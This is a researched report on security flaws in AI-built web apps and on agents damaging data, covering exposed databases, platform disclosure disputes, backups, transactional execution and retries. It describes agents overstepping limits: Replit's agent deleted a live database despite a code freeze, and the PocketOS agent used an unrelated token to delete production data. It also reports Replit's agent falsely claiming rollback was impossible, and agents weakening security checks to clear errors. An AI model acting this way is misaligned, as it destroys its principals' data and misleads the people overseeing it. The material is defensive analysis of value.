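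Palmer says Lovable first denied the problem on social media, then deleted its posts. It acknowledged an email about the wider scan on 24 March but did not reply further. On 14 April, an engineer at the software company Palantir independently found the same weakness and posted about it publicly. Ten days later, Lovable released a security scan for its customers' projects. According to Palmer, the scan checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule was right. The practice's bookings table would have passed with the login rule, even though every patient could read it.

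Palmer tested Linkable again on 24 May. Its new rules restricted logged-in users but not anonymous ones, who could still read the data and could also add records. The testers added a record marked as paid, although nobody had paid. Palmer says a Lovable employee maintained the site.

The official entry in the catalogue of software flaws followed at the end of May. GCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and notes that Lovable disputes it because each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". Lovable's objection is about who is to blame, and the record doesn't show it denying that the tables were open. Lovable is right that only the practice knows who should see a booking, but its software set up the tables for customers who often couldn't check them.

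### A reversed rule and a missing one

In February 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined an education application that Lovable hosted and showcased. The Daily Perspective's *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* (2026) reports that Khan found 16 flaws, six of them critical, and that the exposed data covered 18,697 user records, including those of students at US universities. SC Media explains that a faulty function had the access check backwards, blocking logged-in users and letting strangers in. An attacker could have read records, deleted accounts and sent bulk emails. The headline of TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* overstates the case, since Khan had found security flaws, not malware. ("Vibe coding" means describing software to an AI and trusting the code it writes.)

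Strangers had more access than legitimate users, as with Linkable in May 2025. A check that only looks for whether a rule exists can't catch this mistake. Palmer advises owners to try requests as an anonymous visitor and as one user seeking another's data. The practice would check that Ana, Ben and the visitor each get exactly the rows in the last line of the table above.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had no working row-level security. Its founder said that AI had written all the code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that researchers at the security company could use the public key to read and change the whole live database. The database contained 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations, and 1.5 million tokens, each of which would let its holder post as one of the agents. Some of the conversations included keys for OpenAI's services. Fortune (2026) stresses that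 the database was open to anyone on the internet, not just to logged-in users.

Moltbook's team secured the database within three hours of the report on 31 January 2026, but needed four rounds of repairs. The first two blocked access to the sensitive tables. The researchers then found that they could still edit any post, and after the third repair they found more open tables. The editing flaw was particularly serious because an outsider could have planted prompt injections in other users' posts, which thousands of agents read.

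### Why the scans disagree

Estimates of the share of such applications with security problems range from about 5% to 98%. Besides Palmer's scan, four studies cover large samples or examine applications in depth.

UpGuard, a security company, looked for open databases on sites that use Supabase. *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by the scanner vendor Abbi Labs, summarises the results. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that the security firm Crissy Field and the German newspaper Handelsblatt studied Lovable projects from a public web archive. Symbiotic Security published a scan of apps in *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026), and Deng, Fan and Meng published an academic audit in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026).

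| Sample | Who did the study | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 300,000 sites using Supabase | UpGuard, a security vendor | A "users" table that anyone could read | About 5% |
| 1,645 sites in Lovable's showcase | Two employees of a competitor | Data open through the home page's requests | 10% |
| 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | A security firm and a newspaper | Any database entries sent without a login | 71% |
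| The same projects | The same | Such entries with email addresses in them | 21% |
| 1,072 AI-built sites using Supabase | A security vendor | Any flaw, however minor | 98% |
| The same sites | The same | At least one critical flaw | 16% |
| 200 open-source web applications | Academic and industry researchers | Any exploitable flaw in the code | 91% |

Most of the gap comes from what each study counted. Symbiotic Security found 6,185 flaws, but about half were low-severity or purely informational. Scanners of this kind often report missing browser protections or certificates that will soon expire, which Abbi Labs lists among its checks. These problems are worth fixing, but they don't mean that strangers can read the data.

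In the Crissy Field study, the share of exposed sites depends heavily on the definition of exposure. The 71% that send database entries without a login include many harmless sites, because this is normal for a shop's product list. The 21% with email addresses is closer to a measure of exposure, although some of the addresses may be public contact details. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that about 4,000 applications leaked private data, or about 12% of the projects examined. The leaks included passport scans and, on one forum, more than 200,000 chat messages.

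UpGuard's figure is low partly because it requested a table called "users" from each site, which would have missed the practice's open bookings table. UpGuard also selected sites because they used Supabase, whether or not AI had written them. The headline of Antipov's (2026) Russian news report, *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* ("AI built the application but forgot to lock the database"), may therefore not be true of every site in the count.

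The most relevant figures for how often strangers can read private data range from about 3% to 21%. The lower figure is based on the 9,104 databases in which UpGuard found personal data. The true rate could be higher, because none of the scans behind these figures tried every table or logged in as one user to look for another's records.

### What an audit of the code found

Deng and colleagues had access to the source code, so they could find flaws that an outside scan would miss. They collected 9,041 open-source applications made with Lovable or Anthropic's Claude Code, in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They randomly chose 200 of the 984 web applications that were online.

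Four AI auditors examined each application and produced 11,150 reports in total, many of them describing the same flaws. After removing duplicates and flaws that AI hadn't introduced, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. A validation agent discarded those that clearly couldn't be exploited, and two of the researchers reviewed the remaining 1,287. They kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one of these flaws, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical in severity.

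The study's 91% therefore means more than Symbiotic Security's 98%, though the numbers are similar. It is also harder to dismiss as marketing because the study doesn't promote a scanner. The most common problem was broken access control, which affected 64% of the applications. One belonged to a healthcare provider and exposed a large volume of customer information.

The sample is biased toward open-source projects on GitHub, which may differ from a small firm's private application. Some of the flaws arose because people had published secret files along with their code. The studies show that AI-built applications are often insecure, but none compared them with applications that equally inexperienced people had written by hand, so they don't show whether AI made security worse.

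Deng and colleagues also traced how each flaw arose and found that in 56% of cases, the code broke a security requirement that the user's request hadn't mentioned. For example, the practice's owner might ask for a page where patients can book, but not think to add that patients mustn't read each other's bookings. A demonstration of the page wouldn't reveal the flaw.

Another 15% of the flaws came from designs meant to look good in a demonstration, such as an "encryption" function that only rewrote the text in another format. In 9%, the agent added a protection to new parts of the application but left the older parts without it. In 8%, it removed an error by weakening a security check. Less common causes included temporary code that nobody finished. One application's login function contained a note to add password checking later, and the live version let people in without checking their passwords.

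### Red Access and applications that anyone can open

Row-level security can't protect data if the owner has published an application that shows it to every visitor. In May 2026, the Israeli security company Red Access reported many such cases on Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. It had been looking, on behalf of its customers, for unauthorised use of AI tools.

Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reports that Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items, of which about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land, summarising a WIRED article, instead reports that more than 5,000 applications had essentially no security controls, and that close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data. On either account, the sensitive cases are a small fraction of the 380,000.

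Axios checked several of the applications itself. One had details of clinical trials across the UK, and another had a company's full conversations with its customers. Red Access also reported finding a hospital's summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Some of the applications Axios had seen went offline after their owners heard about the problem.

The platforms that responded said a public application isn't a breach. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said users choose whether an application is public and can change the setting with one click. Base44's spokesperson compared a public application to any other public web page and said the owners of two of the reported applications had deliberately made them public. Netlify didn't respond to Axios.

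The platforms are right that their access controls hadn't failed, but the hospital still may not have meant to publish the conversations. According to the researchers, some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed the setting. Someone who presses "publish" to share a staff schedule with colleagues may not realise that search engines can list it, or that one click would make it private.

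The platforms also complained about how Red Access reported its findings. Replit said it had 24 hours' notice and no list of affected users, while Base44 and Lovable said the report contained no web addresses to investigate. Without such a list, the platforms couldn't warn the owners, and outsiders can't check the count of 5,000. Axios did confirm that some of the cases were real.

### Base44's registration flaw

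A flaw in the platform can expose an application even when its owner is careful. In July 2025, the security company Wiz found such a flaw in Base44, an application builder that the website company Wix had recently bought.

Base44 let companies restrict an application to invited staff, who had to log in through their employer's account system. But the functions for registering a new account didn't check whether an application was private. They required only its identifier, which anyone could find in the application's public address. An outsider could therefore create a valid account in a private application. Wiz confirmed the problem in several companies' applications, including some that handled personnel records.

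Wiz reported the flaw on 9 July, and within 24 hours Base44 was checking an application's privacy settings before allowing anyone to register. Wiz tested the repair. Wix said it found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

All of Base44's customers share one login system, so a single mistake put many of them at risk, and a single repair protected them all without any work on their part. An open table in a Lovable-built application exposes only that application, but somebody has to correct the rules in each affected application separately, and many owners may never hear about the problem.

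Wiz also noticed that one of Base44's three access settings had "private" in its name but let anyone sign up. Like the rule that checks only for a login, it gave access to anyone who created an account.

### Lovable's public projects, February to April 2026

Lovable has two visibility settings that are easy to confuse. One controls who can visit the finished website, and the other controls who can open the project behind it, including the source code and the owner's conversation with the AI. In Lovable's early days, all projects on the free plan were open to the public so that people could learn from each other, but many users thought "public" referred only to the website.

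Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) explains that the company closed off the code and conversations of public projects during 2025. A change to its servers accidentally reopened them, and from 3 February to 20 April 2026, any Lovable user with a link to a public project could read both. Lovable says that private projects and its own hosting service, Lovable Cloud, were never affected.

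An anonymous researcher published the problem on 20 April. The accounts differ on several points.

| | Lovable | The researcher |
|---|---|---|
| What others could read | Source code and conversations of public projects | Those, plus database credentials and customers' data |
| First report | 22 February | 3 March |
| What happened to the reports | An outside company closed them because Lovable's instructions were out of date | Lovable protected new projects and left existing ones open |

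The first difference may be smaller than it looks, because source code can contain database credentials, and The Stack points out that people also paste them into conversations with the AI. *Lovable denies mass data breach* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026) reports that screenshots the researcher posted appear to show people's names, email addresses and dates of birth in one project's conversation. Lovable accurately described which files were open but said little about how sensitive their contents could be.

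The dates are also compatible, because Lovable says several researchers reported the problem and the anonymous one may not have been the first.

It is less clear whether Lovable had protected only new projects. The researcher compared two projects by the same developer. He or she was refused access to the one from April 2026 but could get the full source code of an older one, which the developer had edited ten days earlier. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* repeats the researcher's conclusion that Lovable had patched the flaw for new projects only. But Lovable had made all new projects private by default in November 2025, so the newer project may have been closed because of that setting rather than a patch.

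Lovable's public statements changed over two days. On 20 April it wrote, "We did not suffer a data breach", and blamed unclear documentation. Later that evening, it said its first reply hadn't properly addressed the mistake and admitted that it had accidentally reopened access to the conversations in February. It also said that HackerOne, which sorts outside researchers' reports for Lovable, had closed the reports because it thought the access was intended. On 22 April, Lovable accepted blame for the closed reports too, because it had given HackerOne outdated instructions. It also called its first response dismissive and corrected some of its dates.

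Lovable fixed the flaw within two hours of the public post, but 57 days after the first valid report. Its engineers could evidently fix it quickly once they knew about it. Lovable says it will update the instructions automatically whenever a product change affects access to users' data, and that it is training HackerOne's staff. When it published this account, it was still working out whose projects other users had viewed.

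### Safer defaults, and whether they worked

After the incident, Lovable made all existing public projects private except its official templates. Owners must now opt in to let others copy their projects. The November 2025 change had left older projects as they were.

The incident is some evidence that the earlier default helped. A project started in January 2026 and left on the default setting stayed closed when the server change reopened public ones. But changing the default only for new projects left older ones exposed to the next mistake.

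Supabase has made a similar change. According to Abbi Labs, since 30 October 2026 new tables are no longer reachable through Supabase's programming interface by default, while existing tables keep their current access. If an AI builder now creates a table of treatment notes without writing access rules for it, a visitor's browser can't reach the table.

This won't protect the bookings table, because the page has to reach it. The builder will open the table and must still write the right rules for it. An agent may also respond to an access error by opening the table to everyone, since Deng and colleagues found 100 flaws in which an agent had weakened security to clear an error.

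UpGuard and Crissy Field collected their data before Supabase's change, so their scans can't yet show whether it has worked. Palmer found open data on 10% of the showcased sites, and Ganglani's figure for the later sample comes to about 12%, but the two studies chose their sites and defined exposure differently, so they can't show whether Lovable's applications have improved since 2025. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* says that builders have improved their defaults, but that wrong or incomplete row-level security is still the most common flaw in its scans. Pluto Security sells protection against such flaws, but its claim fits the education application, whose access check was present but wrong. A fair test of Supabase's change would use the same method to scan applications built just before and just after it.

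Deng and colleagues provide better evidence about another kind of default, the instructions a platform gives its coding agent. They took 70 of the flaws they had found, restored each project to the point before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They tried eight set-ups three times for each flaw and counted how often the same or a similar flaw came back.

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back, out of 210 |
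|---|---|
| Short request from a non-expert, mid-range model (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 54 (26%) |
| Same, with "ready for production" added | 23 (11%) |
| Same, with security guidance built into the agent | 25 (12%) |
| Same, asking for well-structured code | 48 (23%) |
| Same, asking the agent to review its changes | 50 (24%) |
| Same request, stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 (26%) |
| Same request, weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 (40%) |
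| Detailed technical request | 96 (46%) |

The two most effective changes cut the rate by more than half, and a platform could apply either to every project without the owner doing anything. Detailed technical requests raised the rate considerably, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less judgement. The stronger model did no better than the mid-range one. All three models are now out of date, so current rates may differ. The researchers also chose tasks in which an agent had already gone wrong once, so the 26% rate does not apply to ordinary requests.

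In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back, the agent recognised the risk but still produced the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment. A warning is of little use to the physiotherapist, who may not understand it. Deng and colleagues recommend preventing the agent from finishing the task while a risk is unresolved. For the booking page, the platform could block publication until a test shows that Ben can't read Ana's appointments.

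## Making an agent's mistakes reversible

Suppose the earlier controls fail and the physiotherapy practice's agent deletes the appointments table from the live database. The practice now needs to restore the data to its earlier state. A backup can reverse a deletion that permission checks failed to prevent. Restoring the table doesn't require knowing why it disappeared, so the same backup helps whether the cause was a prompt injection, a misunderstanding by the agent or a mistake by the owner.

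### Ways to get data back

A snapshot records the contents of a disk or database at one moment. Many storage systems save only what has changed since the last snapshot, which is faster than copying everything. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) tested a prototype that copied an entire 250-megabyte project before each command that might change it. The prototype restored the project after all 20 failures in the test, but installing a software package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but the increase between those times is 39%.

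A snapshot may disappear along with the disk it protects. A backup should therefore be on separate storage, and the agent should have no credential that can delete it.

Point-in-time recovery combines a full copy of the database with a log of every later change. To restore the appointments, the platform loads the copy and replays the log up to just before the deletion.

With delayed deletion, the platform makes the data unavailable immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. Anyone who notices the deletion during that period can cancel it.

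Platforms can also separate environments, so that the agent works on a development database with test data while patients use the production database. This helps prevent damage to production data. It also makes the agent's mistakes easy to reverse, because the owner can discard a damaged test database and create another. The separation fails if the agent can find a credential for the production database.

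### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is how much recent data a restoration loses, measured in time, and the recovery time is how long the restoration takes. If the practice backs up its database at 3:00 every night and the agent deletes the appointments at 15:00, restoring the backup loses 12 hours of bookings. If the owner notices after an hour and the restoration takes two, the booking page works again at 18:00.

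Point-in-time recovery could restore nearly all of those 12 hours, but only if someone had turned it on beforehand. *Point-in-Time Recovery*, a documentation page from the hosting company Railway, explains that the history begins with the first full copy made after the feature is turned on.

Restoring the whole database to 14:59 also removes any correct changes made since then, such as new patient registrations. Railway avoids this by building the restored database beside the original, so the owner can copy back only the missing table.

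An untested backup may be incomplete or unreadable. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends practising a restoration into a spare database and noting how long it takes (the actual recovery time) and how old the restored data is (the actual recovery point).

### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent. He told the agent to freeze the code, meaning to change nothing without permission. By SaaStr's count, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. Around 18 July, it still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

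The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and nothing in the platform enforced it. Replit also used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. A command that would have been harmless on test data therefore destroyed the real records.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's 19 July post saying that the rollback had worked. The Stack (2025) found that Replit's documentation already described rollback as covering database changes.

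SaaStr says the agent "lied", but also that it had no access to Replit's internal documentation about rollback, which would explain the false answer just as well. Lemkin told Fortune that, with hindsight, he would have challenged the answer. An owner who believes such an answer may never try to restore the data, so the platform should show the available backups in its own interface, independently of the agent.

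Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation was then in beta. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that a planning mode doesn't really enforce a code freeze.

Replit's current documentation says the agent can't modify the production database, though it can usually read a copy of it. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database, such as deleting a column, reach production when the owner publishes. Replit first flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy of production, and asks for approval. The physiotherapist could still approve a harmful change without understanding it. The published application also writes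 to the production database, so faulty code from the agent can damage records there. Replit's separation of the development and production databases doesn't cover a database the owner has connected from another company.

The method that recovered Lemkin's data now restores only the development database. For production, Replit provides point-in-time recovery, which is on by default with a seven-day history. Customers on the more expensive plans can extend the history to 28 days, and any customer can turn the recovery feature off.

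### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database.

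In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane, who founded Railway customer PocketOS, says the agent found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's programming interface, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups stored with it.

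The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

Crane's post quotes a "confession" in which the agent lists the safety rules it broke and says it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The agent wrote this explanation after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The other failures are easier to establish because Railway confirms most of them.

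Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo this, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway had designed the API for scripts written by people who knew what they were asking for.

Crane says Railway's tokens had no scopes and each had full power, but Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Railway's setup process made that kind the easiest to create. The narrower tokens he describes limit which project a program can reach but not what it can do there, so a project token for managing the live site's domains could presumably have deleted the site's database too.

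They also differ about the backups. Crane concluded from Railway's documentation that the backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for events such as fires and hardware failures. PocketOS could not restore from those itself, so they were of little use to it for the first few days.

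On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Little data seems to have been permanently lost, but recovery took about three days.

Other customers couldn't count on the same result. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong volume through the same interface on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS case. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not offer to restore the data from a disaster backup.

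Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, according to its *Changelog #0288*. It also delays deleting the volume's backups and says it will make each token's scope clearer.

### How much each choice would have saved

Three different choices by the platform would each have reduced PocketOS's loss. The recovery times for the alternatives below are estimates.

| Choice | What would have happened | Data missing | Recovery time |
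|---|---|---|---|
| None of them (the actual case) | Railway deleted the volume at once, and its backups became unavailable | Three months, until Railway's recovery | About three days |
| A token that could change only domains | Railway would have refused the deletion | None | None |
| A 48-hour delay in the programming interface | PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion | None, or almost none | Minutes |
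| Automatic daily backups outside the volume | PocketOS could have restored the latest one | Up to a day | Hours |

The delay would have worked because Crane noticed and contacted Railway within ten minutes. The narrow token has the best result in the table, but it wouldn't help if the agent's task required access to the database. Separate backups lose some data, but they also protect against a failed disk or a deletion that nobody notices for days.

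Delayed deletion is probably the best default of the three for an owner who can't read code, because it needs no set-up and doesn't depend on the owner choosing the right token.

### Losses that the delay doesn't cover

The 48-hour period in Railway's change applies to deleting a volume, not to wiping its contents, according to a reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026). The user had asked for help in May 2026 after replacing a volume.

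The same month, a command run inside the database deleted the bookings, customer records and financial records of a business that runs science classes for children. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway to check its disaster backups, as Railway had done for PocketOS. The accepted answer was that those safeguards didn't apply because the volume was intact. If the practice's agent deletes the appointments table but leaves the database running, the practice is in the same position and needs its own backup.

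Backups may also cost extra. In July, denseflux (2026) reported in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* that Railway's own agent had connected a new program to the live database, overwriting it. Railway's automated support account refused to restore the data and advised switching on backups. It insisted that the customer's cheaper plan included them, and corrected itself only after the customer posted a screenshot showing that the plan did not.

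Even a well-designed deletion delay can end before anyone notices the mistake. Suppose the agent deletes the practice's whole volume at 18:00 on Friday and the owner discovers this at 6:00 on Monday. The 48-hour delay ended on Sunday evening, so the owner can recover the data only from a copy stored elsewhere. A week's delay would cover a weekend or a short holiday, but the platform would also keep sensitive data longer after someone deliberately deleted it.

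Slow corruption is harder to reverse, because the backups copy the errors too. Suppose a bug in the booking page starts saving some patients' phone numbers under the wrong names, and the owner notices 40 days later. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months, and its point-in-time history for this type of database goes back about four weeks. All the daily and weekly backups and the whole point-in-time history would contain errors. The newest clean monthly backup would be between 40 and 70 days old. Restoring it would erase more than a month of real bookings, so the owner would have to use it as a reference and correct the phone numbers one by one. Regular checks on the data would help more than additional recent backups.

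Restoring a database also doesn't change anything outside it. When PocketOS went back to its three-month-old backup, its newest customers no longer had accounts, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. A refund can compensate for a mistaken payment, though it takes time and may cost a fee. If a patient has read an email containing someone else's medical details, the practice can apologise and ask the patient to delete it, but it can't make the details secret again.

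### Holding changes back until a check

Transactional execution is meant to catch mistakes before they become permanent. Databases have long grouped related changes into transactions, so that either all of the changes take effect or none do. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an agent's whole task.

Suppose the practice's owner asks the agent to move Friday's patients to Monday and email them. Under a system like Cordon, the agent would make its changes in a private copy, and its emails would wait in an outbox. Cordon records how each result led to the next, so it can detect, for example, that an email draws on a confidential file. When the task is finished, it checks all the changes and emails together against a set of rules. If they pass, Cordon makes the changes permanent and sends the emails; otherwise, it discards both.

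This catches some combinations of steps that are harmful even though each step looks harmless on its own. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and posts the summary to the team's chat, which may leak the key.

Chen and colleagues wrote 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action, such as deleting an unusually large number of files. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Rules modelled on existing defences stopped 14 and detected another 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45 before any harm occurred.

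The average task took 25.55 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.35 seconds (22.7% longer) when the test approved the risky actions, including the wait for approval. When the test rejected them, it took 23.64 seconds (7.5% less) because the agent stopped early without finishing the task.

The researchers also staged five failures, three times each. Cordon undid the damage in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the work could continue in all 15 trials. Resetting the project with Git, the usual tool for tracking code changes, typically left 73 differences behind, although a clean-up step removed most of them. On two sets of ordinary tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

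The perfect score is good evidence that Cordon's mechanism works, but not that it would stop every harmful action in real use. The researchers built the 45 workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, and used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Like any other check, Cordon also controls only the tools that go through it.

To hold back emails reliably, such a system also needs someone to label the email tool correctly. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tested a similar system with 500 emails that should not be sent, for instance because a later step had failed. Atomix sent none of them, and it delivered all 500 legitimate emails in a companion test. A method that acted first and tried to compensate afterwards sent 400 of the unwanted emails. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool, Atomix sent 300.

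Atomix leaves the operator to add checks on whether an action makes sense. An email with Ana's appointment details could go out to Ben if he is an approved recipient and every step of the task succeeded. The practice could briefly delay messages like this to give the receptionist a chance to spot the wrong name and cancel.

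## Outages, retries and long-running tasks

The physiotherapy practice's agent needs five services to move Friday's patients to Monday: a model provider, a sandbox, the database, a calendar connector and an email connector. If one stops responding halfway through, some patients have new appointments, others don't, and the owner may not know which. This can happen without an attack or any mistake by the agent.

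### Five services and fifty steps

A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for nearly 9 hours a year. If a task needs five such services and they fail independently, all five work about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵), so at least one is down for about 44 hours a year.

Long tasks are more likely than short ones to run into an outage. If those 44 hours came as 44 one-hour outages, a one-minute request would run into one about 0.5% of the time and an eight-hour task about 4.5% of the time.

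Individual steps can also fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, an agent finishes a 50-step task only 60.5% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Retrying each failed step once raises that to about 99.5% (0.9999⁵⁰), because a step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01).

That figure assumes that the platform detects every failure. If it detected only half of them, the agent would finish about 78% of the time. The figure also assumes that the two attempts fail independently, but during an outage, a retry two seconds later reaches the same broken service.

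### A payment that goes through twice

Retrying is dangerous when the first attempt worked. Suppose the agent charges Ana a £40 deposit. The payment service takes the money, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. The agent can't distinguish this from a payment that never happened, so it may try again and charge Ana a total of £80.

An idempotent action avoids this because it has the same effect whether the agent carries it out once or several times. Setting Ana's appointment to 10:00 is idempotent, but moving it an hour later is not. A payment service can make a charge idempotent by accepting an identifier with it. The orchestration layer creates the identifier, saves it before the first attempt and sends it with every attempt. If the service has already processed a charge with that identifier, it returns the earlier result instead of charging again. Ordinary software should create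 the identifier rather than the model, which might generate a new one for each attempt.

Ana now pays only once, but the practice may still not know whether she has paid. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested these two problems separately. It replayed saved model responses that added alerts, updated support tickets or changed the status of cases in a test database. The test software crashed the system, dropped replies or repeated requests at chosen moments, and a separate log recorded what actually happened in the database.

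The full system recorded each action before attempting it and gave it an identifier that the database checked. After a failure, it also queried the database to find out whether the action had taken place, a step called reconciliation. The table shows the Linux results; the Windows results were almost identical.

| What went wrong | Each of three simpler systems | Full system without reconciliation | Full system |
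|---|---|---|---|
| Action repeated after a crash or duplicate request | 117 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Action repeated after a lost or delayed reply | 66 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Outcome unknown after a lost or delayed reply | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The identifiers and the database's checks were enough to prevent duplicates, but the system needed reconciliation to determine whether an action had happened. The simpler systems avoided some duplicates by luck. In 34 of the lost-reply trials, the database rejected the second attempt because the case no longer had its old status.

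The full system handled about 42 actions a second on Linux, compared with 319 for the simplest one. The slower speed would matter little to an agent that waits several seconds for each reply from its model. Xu built all the systems and the database, and reused 24 cases across thousands of trials. The simpler systems also had no way to recover, so they were bound to fail at it. The experiment shows that the safeguards work as designed, but it doesn't measure how often real agents pay twice.

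### Saved progress

Under durable execution, the platform saves the result of each step in storage that survives a crash. A new process can then load the saved results and continue from the first unfinished step. The platform has to save the model's replies too, because the model might choose a different plan if asked again. The step that was under way during the crash still needs reconciliation.

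The benefit of letting an agent resume from where it failed grows quickly with the length of the task. If each step succeeds with probability p, and every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, finishing n steps takes an average of (1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ) step attempts. At 99% success, a 50-step task takes about 65 attempts, compared with 51 if the agent can resume. A 500-step task takes about 15,000 attempts, compared with 505.

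Saved progress can go out of date. If the agent resumes after six hours, somebody may have booked the free slot it found on Monday, or the owner may have moved the patients by hand. The agent should recheck old results before acting on them.

### Time limits, spending limits and clean stops

Without a time limit, an agent may wait forever for a lost reply. If the limit is too short, the agent treats slow but successful actions as failures and retries them, which is another reason to make actions idempotent.

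Retries can also overload a service that is recovering. If a connector, the orchestration layer and the agent each make three attempts, one request can become 27. The usual remedy is to wait longer after each failure, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, and to add a random delay so that thousands of agents don't all retry at once. Agents can also bring down a service through heavy use alone, as they did to OpenAI's package server in July 2026.

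A spending limit stops an agent from retrying all night at its owner's expense, but only if the provider counts usage correctly. IsDown's *Issues with Increased Codex Usage Rate* (2026) records an incident in March when OpenAI's coding agent used up customers' allowances too quickly for about six hours, so some customers reached their limits early.

When a task reaches a limit or its owner cancels it, the platform should start no new steps and give the current one a short time to finish, because killing the process at once could cut off the reply to a payment request. The platform can then save the progress, withdraw the agent's credentials and give the owner a list of what the agent has done, including any action whose outcome is unknown. But if an attacker may control the agent, the platform should withdraw the credentials first and deal with the unfinished work later.

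### Faults injected into agents' tools

Most tests of agents assume that the agents' tools work. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, put a program between agents and their tools to return error messages, alter results, and delay or drop replies. They based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source projects that make connectors.

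The researchers gave 25 tasks to two open models from the same family, one about six times the size of the other, in three agent frameworks. They repeated each combination three times with and without faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. A language model graded the results.

Faults reduced the average score for completing the task from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished more than 90% of the runs with faults, so a platform that checked only whether a run had finished would have missed most of this drop. Scores fell most on tasks that needed live data. The score fell 97% on a task about trends in computer games but only 19% on one about converting units, since a model can do that arithmetic itself.

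The larger model was no better at handling faults. It finished 91.1% of the runs that had faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, a difference that could be due to chance. The choice of framework seemed to matter more, but the evidence is weak because the frameworks called tools different numbers of times and so encountered different numbers of faults.

About 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, meaning they would continue until someone repaired the tool. Iannillo and colleagues call this a stress test, because people are more likely to report a lasting fault than a brief one. The 60% drop therefore doesn't estimate how agents perform on an ordinary day. Both models are also weak by current standards.

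*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) shows which faults retries can fix. The researchers tested five agents on 120 scenarios with faulty tools. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. When a tool timed out, retrying raised the weakest agent's success rate from as low as 30% to 100%. When a tool returned out-of-date information, that agent succeeded only 30% or 40% of the time, whatever remedy the researchers tried. The agents usually used the wrong data confidently instead of crashing. If the practice's calendar connector returns last week's free slots, retrying won't help, but the platform could reject any result without a recent timestamp.

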